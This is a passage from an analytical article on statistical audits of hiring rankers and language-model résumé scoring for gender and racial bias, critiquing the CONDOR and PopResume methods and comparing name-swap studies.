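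In the semi-synthetic tests, Ferrara and colleagues kept the real features of people in the COMPAS and Adult datasets and generated the rankings themselves. CONDOR's evidence of direct influence grew stronger as β rose. When they replaced the protected attribute with random numbers, CONDOR correctly found no direct influence at any β, but two rival methods, partial distance correlation and a kernel-based test called KCI, still detected a dependence.

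The verdicts on COMPAS were less reliable. When β was below 0.5, every method returned "no influence". Ferrara and colleagues count this as correct, but a β of 0.4 gives the protected part 40% of the weight, so the tests missed direct influence that was built into the rankings. This is probably because predictions from protected attributes alone vary little from person to person, so even a large weight moves few people in the ranking. A verdict of "no influence" therefore means only that the test did not detect any. At intermediate values of β, the tests labelled some rankings "indirect", although those rankings also used C directly.

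Finally, Ferrara and colleagues applied CONDOR to five real datasets, ranging from 1,044 Portuguese school pupils to 50,000 smartphone users. They ranked people by the outcome recorded in each dataset, such as income in Adult, so none of the rankings came from an employer or program. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but race in Adult showed a direct one. This means that income is related to race among people with the same 12 recorded features. Employers' bias could explain this, but so could a qualification that the dataset leaves out.

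### A postcode on the list of relevant features

CONDOR makes no provision for disallowed mediators. Suppose the employer in the original postcode example stops using group membership and scores everyone with the c− formula, 50 + 6r + 20x. If the auditor lists both postcode and experience as task-relevant, position will be unrelated to group once both are fixed, and the verdict will be "indirect". The verdict would be the same if the employer also ignored postcodes. Yet the groups differ by 5.0 points when the employer uses postcodes, 3.0 of them due to postcodes, and by 2.0 points when it ignores them, all due to experience.

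If the auditor leaves postcode off the list, its influence remains after the correction for experience and the verdict becomes "direct". A change from "indirect" to "direct" when the auditor repeats the audit without postcode therefore indicates that postcodes carry part of the difference, though not how much.

In his thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) uses a different method, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to detect proxies. It starts from Shapley values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual features. A second model then predicts people's group from these contributions, and the ranker fails if the predictions are better than chance. This method requires more access than CONDOR because someone has to calculate the contributions. It also does not separate allowed from disallowed mediators. More members of c+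 have experience, so the contribution of experience would help the second model predict their group, and an employer who ranked people only by experience would fail.

### How PopResume works

Most hiring experiments put different names on otherwise identical résumés. Yu and colleagues wanted résumés in which gender, race, education, experience and address are correlated as they are among American workers. They drew the gender, race, age, state and education of employed people aged 18 to 44 from a Census Bureau survey, and estimated years of experience from a long-running study of households. They chose first names from birth-name records to match each person's gender and age, and surnames from census figures to match the person's race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools and employers.

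The result was 60,884 résumés: 17,632 for nurses, 16,188 for schoolteachers, 13,370 for software developers, 7,784 for accountants and 5,910 for construction labourers. Four language models scored the text from 0 to 100 for suitability. Four vision-language models, which accept images, scored pictures of the résumés with and without a synthetic photograph of the applicant. The models included Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which newer models have since replaced.

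Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes (gender and race) and four models per format gave 120 cases. Yu and colleagues describe five patterns, and one case can fit several of them.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé does not state the trait | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel, with no detectable total effect | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
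| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

The 80 cases in the first row are those without photographs.

### Accountants and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite

One of the largest direct effects appeared when Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored the text résumés of accountants. Positive numbers favour men. The last column shows the figures we would get if the true direct effect were zero and all the error were in the proxy effect.

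| Effect of gender | Estimate (95% interval) | If the direct effect is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.08 (0.90 to 1.26) | 1.08 |
| Direct | 5.25 (4.76 to 5.71) | 0 |
| Through proxies (name and state) | −6.21 (−6.84 to −5.59) | −0.96 |
| Through qualifications | 2.03 (1.52 to 2.55) | 2.03 |

If the estimates are correct, the model adds more than 5 points for being a man, subtracts more than 6 for men's names and addresses, and adds 2 for their education and experience. Someone who saw only the total of about 1 point would miss two very large biases.

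This reading is doubtful because gender does not appear in the text, and the rules that Yu and colleagues describe for writing the résumés do not use it after the first name is drawn. Apart from details filled in at random, the model's input depends only on the name, state, education, experience and age. Two applicants who match on these would therefore get the same score on average, whatever their gender. If the estimator used the mediators in full detail, the true direct effect would be zero.

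Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer gender from names or education and then use it directly. The models may well work this way, but Yu and colleagues classify names as proxies, so the influence of a name through inferred gender belongs to the proxy path. One can also treat a name as a signal of gender and count its influence as direct, as Weinberger allows, but then that influence has to be removed from the proxy path. Neither classification explains why the two paths should have large effects in opposite directions.

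A model may also be able to infer a trait without using it. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on 620 résumés that differed only in a section on community activities and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time on average, and always when the clues were explicit. When they scored the same résumés for suitability, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

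### What broad categories do to a direct effect

One possible source of error is the merging of names, states and education levels into broad categories. Ou and Nabi (2026), in *Coarsening Bias from Variable Discretization in Causal Functionals*, show that the error within a category is approximately

(change in score per unit of the mediator) × (difference between the groups' average mediator values within the category)

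It disappears if either factor is zero. In PopResume, a first name counts as female-typical if birth records indicate a more than 75% chance that it belongs to a woman. Suppose that within this category women's names are 98% female on average and men's are 85% female, and that a model deducts 0.1 points for each percentage point female. Men in the category then score 1.3 points more than women on average, and the estimator assigns that difference to the direct path.

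Using four times as many categories of equal width reduces the error to about a quarter. Ou and Nabi also propose correcting the error by evaluating the score at the average mediator value of the c− members in each category. With this correction, the same increase in categories reduces the remaining error to about a sixteenth.

The error can be very large when a mediator carries most of the effect. In a simulated example from 2021 in *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series*, the true direct effect was 1 and the total effect was 17, but the estimated direct effect was 13 after the analyst cut the mediator into four equal groups. If a yes-or-no mediator is sometimes recorded wrongly, and equally often in both groups, the estimated direct effect is also too large and the indirect effect too small, according to *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (2024).

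But merging does not easily explain the figures for accountants. If more feminine names steadily lowered the score, merging would move part of the name effect to the direct path and leave the rest where it was, so both parts would have the same sign. The signs are opposite for accountants, as they are in 19 of the 26 cases without photographs in which Yu and colleagues found a direct effect of gender.

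### Too few men with women's names

Poor overlap could produce opposite signs. Estimating the direct effect requires ψ, the average score if women kept their names, states and qualifications but the direct arrow were set to "male". The data for ψ come from men whose profiles, including their names, resemble women's. If half of the 7,784 accountants were men and 2% of those men had female-typical names, about 78 men would have to stand in for nearly all the women.

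The direct effect is ψ minus the women's average, and the indirect effect is the men's average minus ψ. An estimate of ψ that is 5 points too high adds 5 points to the direct effect and subtracts 5 from the indirect effect, leaving the total correct. The formulas also use the average score for men with women's names and states but men's qualifications, and the estimate of that average depends on the same few men. If both estimates are too high by the same amount, the qualification effect is still correct, and all of the error in the indirect effect is in the proxy effect.

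This is how the last column of the accountants' table was calculated. It suggests a much less dramatic result, in which men gain 2 points from their qualifications and women gain about 1 from their names and states. The direct and proxy effects add up to −0.96 in both columns, so their sum is more trustworthy than either effect alone. The narrow interval around 5.25 does not show that the estimate is reliable, because bootstrap intervals do not reveal poor overlap.

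Findings that direct and proxy effects cancel are especially vulnerable to error in ψ. For Mistral-7B and construction labourers, the direct effect was −2.429 and the proxy effect was 2.428. Yu and colleagues interpret such cases as discrimination that a total effect would hide, but an error in ψ would create the same near-perfect cancellation in a model with no bias on either path.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked whether their method recovers a known bias, and suggest testing it on models with a planted one. An auditor could run a simpler check by scoring the résumés with a formula that uses only names, states, education and experience, so that the direct effect is zero by construction. If the estimator still gave a direct effect of several points, the 49 findings of direct discrimination would need another explanation.

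Real résumés might contain routes that PopResume's rules exclude. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender could still be recovered from anonymised German résumés written by language models, even after gendered wording was removed, whereas ethnicity was hard to recover. If a ranker responded to the remaining differences in wording, an auditor without a variable for wording would report their effect as direct.

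### Adding a photograph

A photograph shows gender and is not among the listed mediators, so its influence counts as direct. Yu and colleagues report that adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect of gender in 8 of 20 comparisons. The clearest case is InternVL2-8B with construction labourers, where that effect rose from 0.14 to 7.36 points in men's favour.

Other comparisons are harder to believe. When Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored images of construction labourers' résumés, the direct effect of gender fell from 2.96 to 0.44 after the photographs were added. Showing applicants' gender seems unlikely to make a model use it less, so the 2.96 was probably largely error.

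The change in the total effect is a safer measure of the effect of photographs, because it does not depend on how anyone groups names. For InternVL2-8B, that change was 7.1 points, which confirms the finding. For Gemini with accountants, the direct effect rose by 1.8 points but the total effect rose by only 0.35. The photographs may also differ in ways that Yu and colleagues did not control, such as hairstyle or glasses.

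### What swapping names measures

Changing the name on a résumé and scoring it again requires no causal graph, and it avoids the overlap problem because the auditor creates the missing résumé. But this method measures less than PopResume is designed to measure. Education and experience stay the same, and the address usually does too, so the swap cannot reveal effects through qualifications and usually misses effects through address.

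Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real entry-level jobs, using 24,024 pairs of profiles per model that differed only in a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. In the gender tests, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women.

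PopResume also tests Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, and reports a total effect of race that favours *white* accountants by 0.66 points. The two findings are compatible. In PopResume, white accountants gained 2.42 points through qualifications and lost 1.77 through the other paths combined. A name swap leaves out the effect through qualifications and measures something closer to the combined effect of the other paths, although the two studies also differ in their groups, jobs and outcomes.

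Name effects may be very small in more recent models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, they ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places in a list of four. Their limits for lending and triage rankings were looser, so those results are less conclusive.

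#### The name and the words around it

Several studies find that an audit's result depends on the choice of cue. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%.

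They then separated the two kinds of cue on 300 résumés and four models. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate for every model in both recruiter roles. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three models in one role and one model in the other. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. This experiment is a path-specific analysis, but it leaves open the usual question of whether the effect through descriptions is justified. An employer might defend a preference for decisive applicants, but not if people describe equally decisive women as empathetic.

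*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect and explicit statements as cues. A single cue led to a different conclusion from the majority of cues in 32% of comparisons by race and 23% by gender. *AgentFairBench* (2026) does not interpret its results for Hispanic names as effects of race, because the names also suggest that someone is an immigrant. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) likewise uses racial labels only as shorthand for what a name signals.

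#### The form of the question

When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. But most of the models tended to choose whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models returned a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that models always tied candidates who differed only in name, but also tied those who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The rankings became informative only when they mixed applications of different quality. Being first on the list then improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any group difference they measured. In another test, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5, but Vohra and Ravikiran discovered that they had mistakenly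 attached the Black names to weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

#### Swapping names in realistic résumés

PopResume's files would allow an auditor to combine the two approaches. For each woman's résumé, the auditor could draw a first name from those of men of the same age, change nothing else and have the model score the résumé again. The average change in score would be the effect through first names, with each name weighted by how common it is in the population. The auditor could then do the same for states, and for education and experience together. Each step switches one arrow, so the auditor needs no regression to estimate how a model would score a man with a woman's name, and doesn't have to treat any two names as equivalent.
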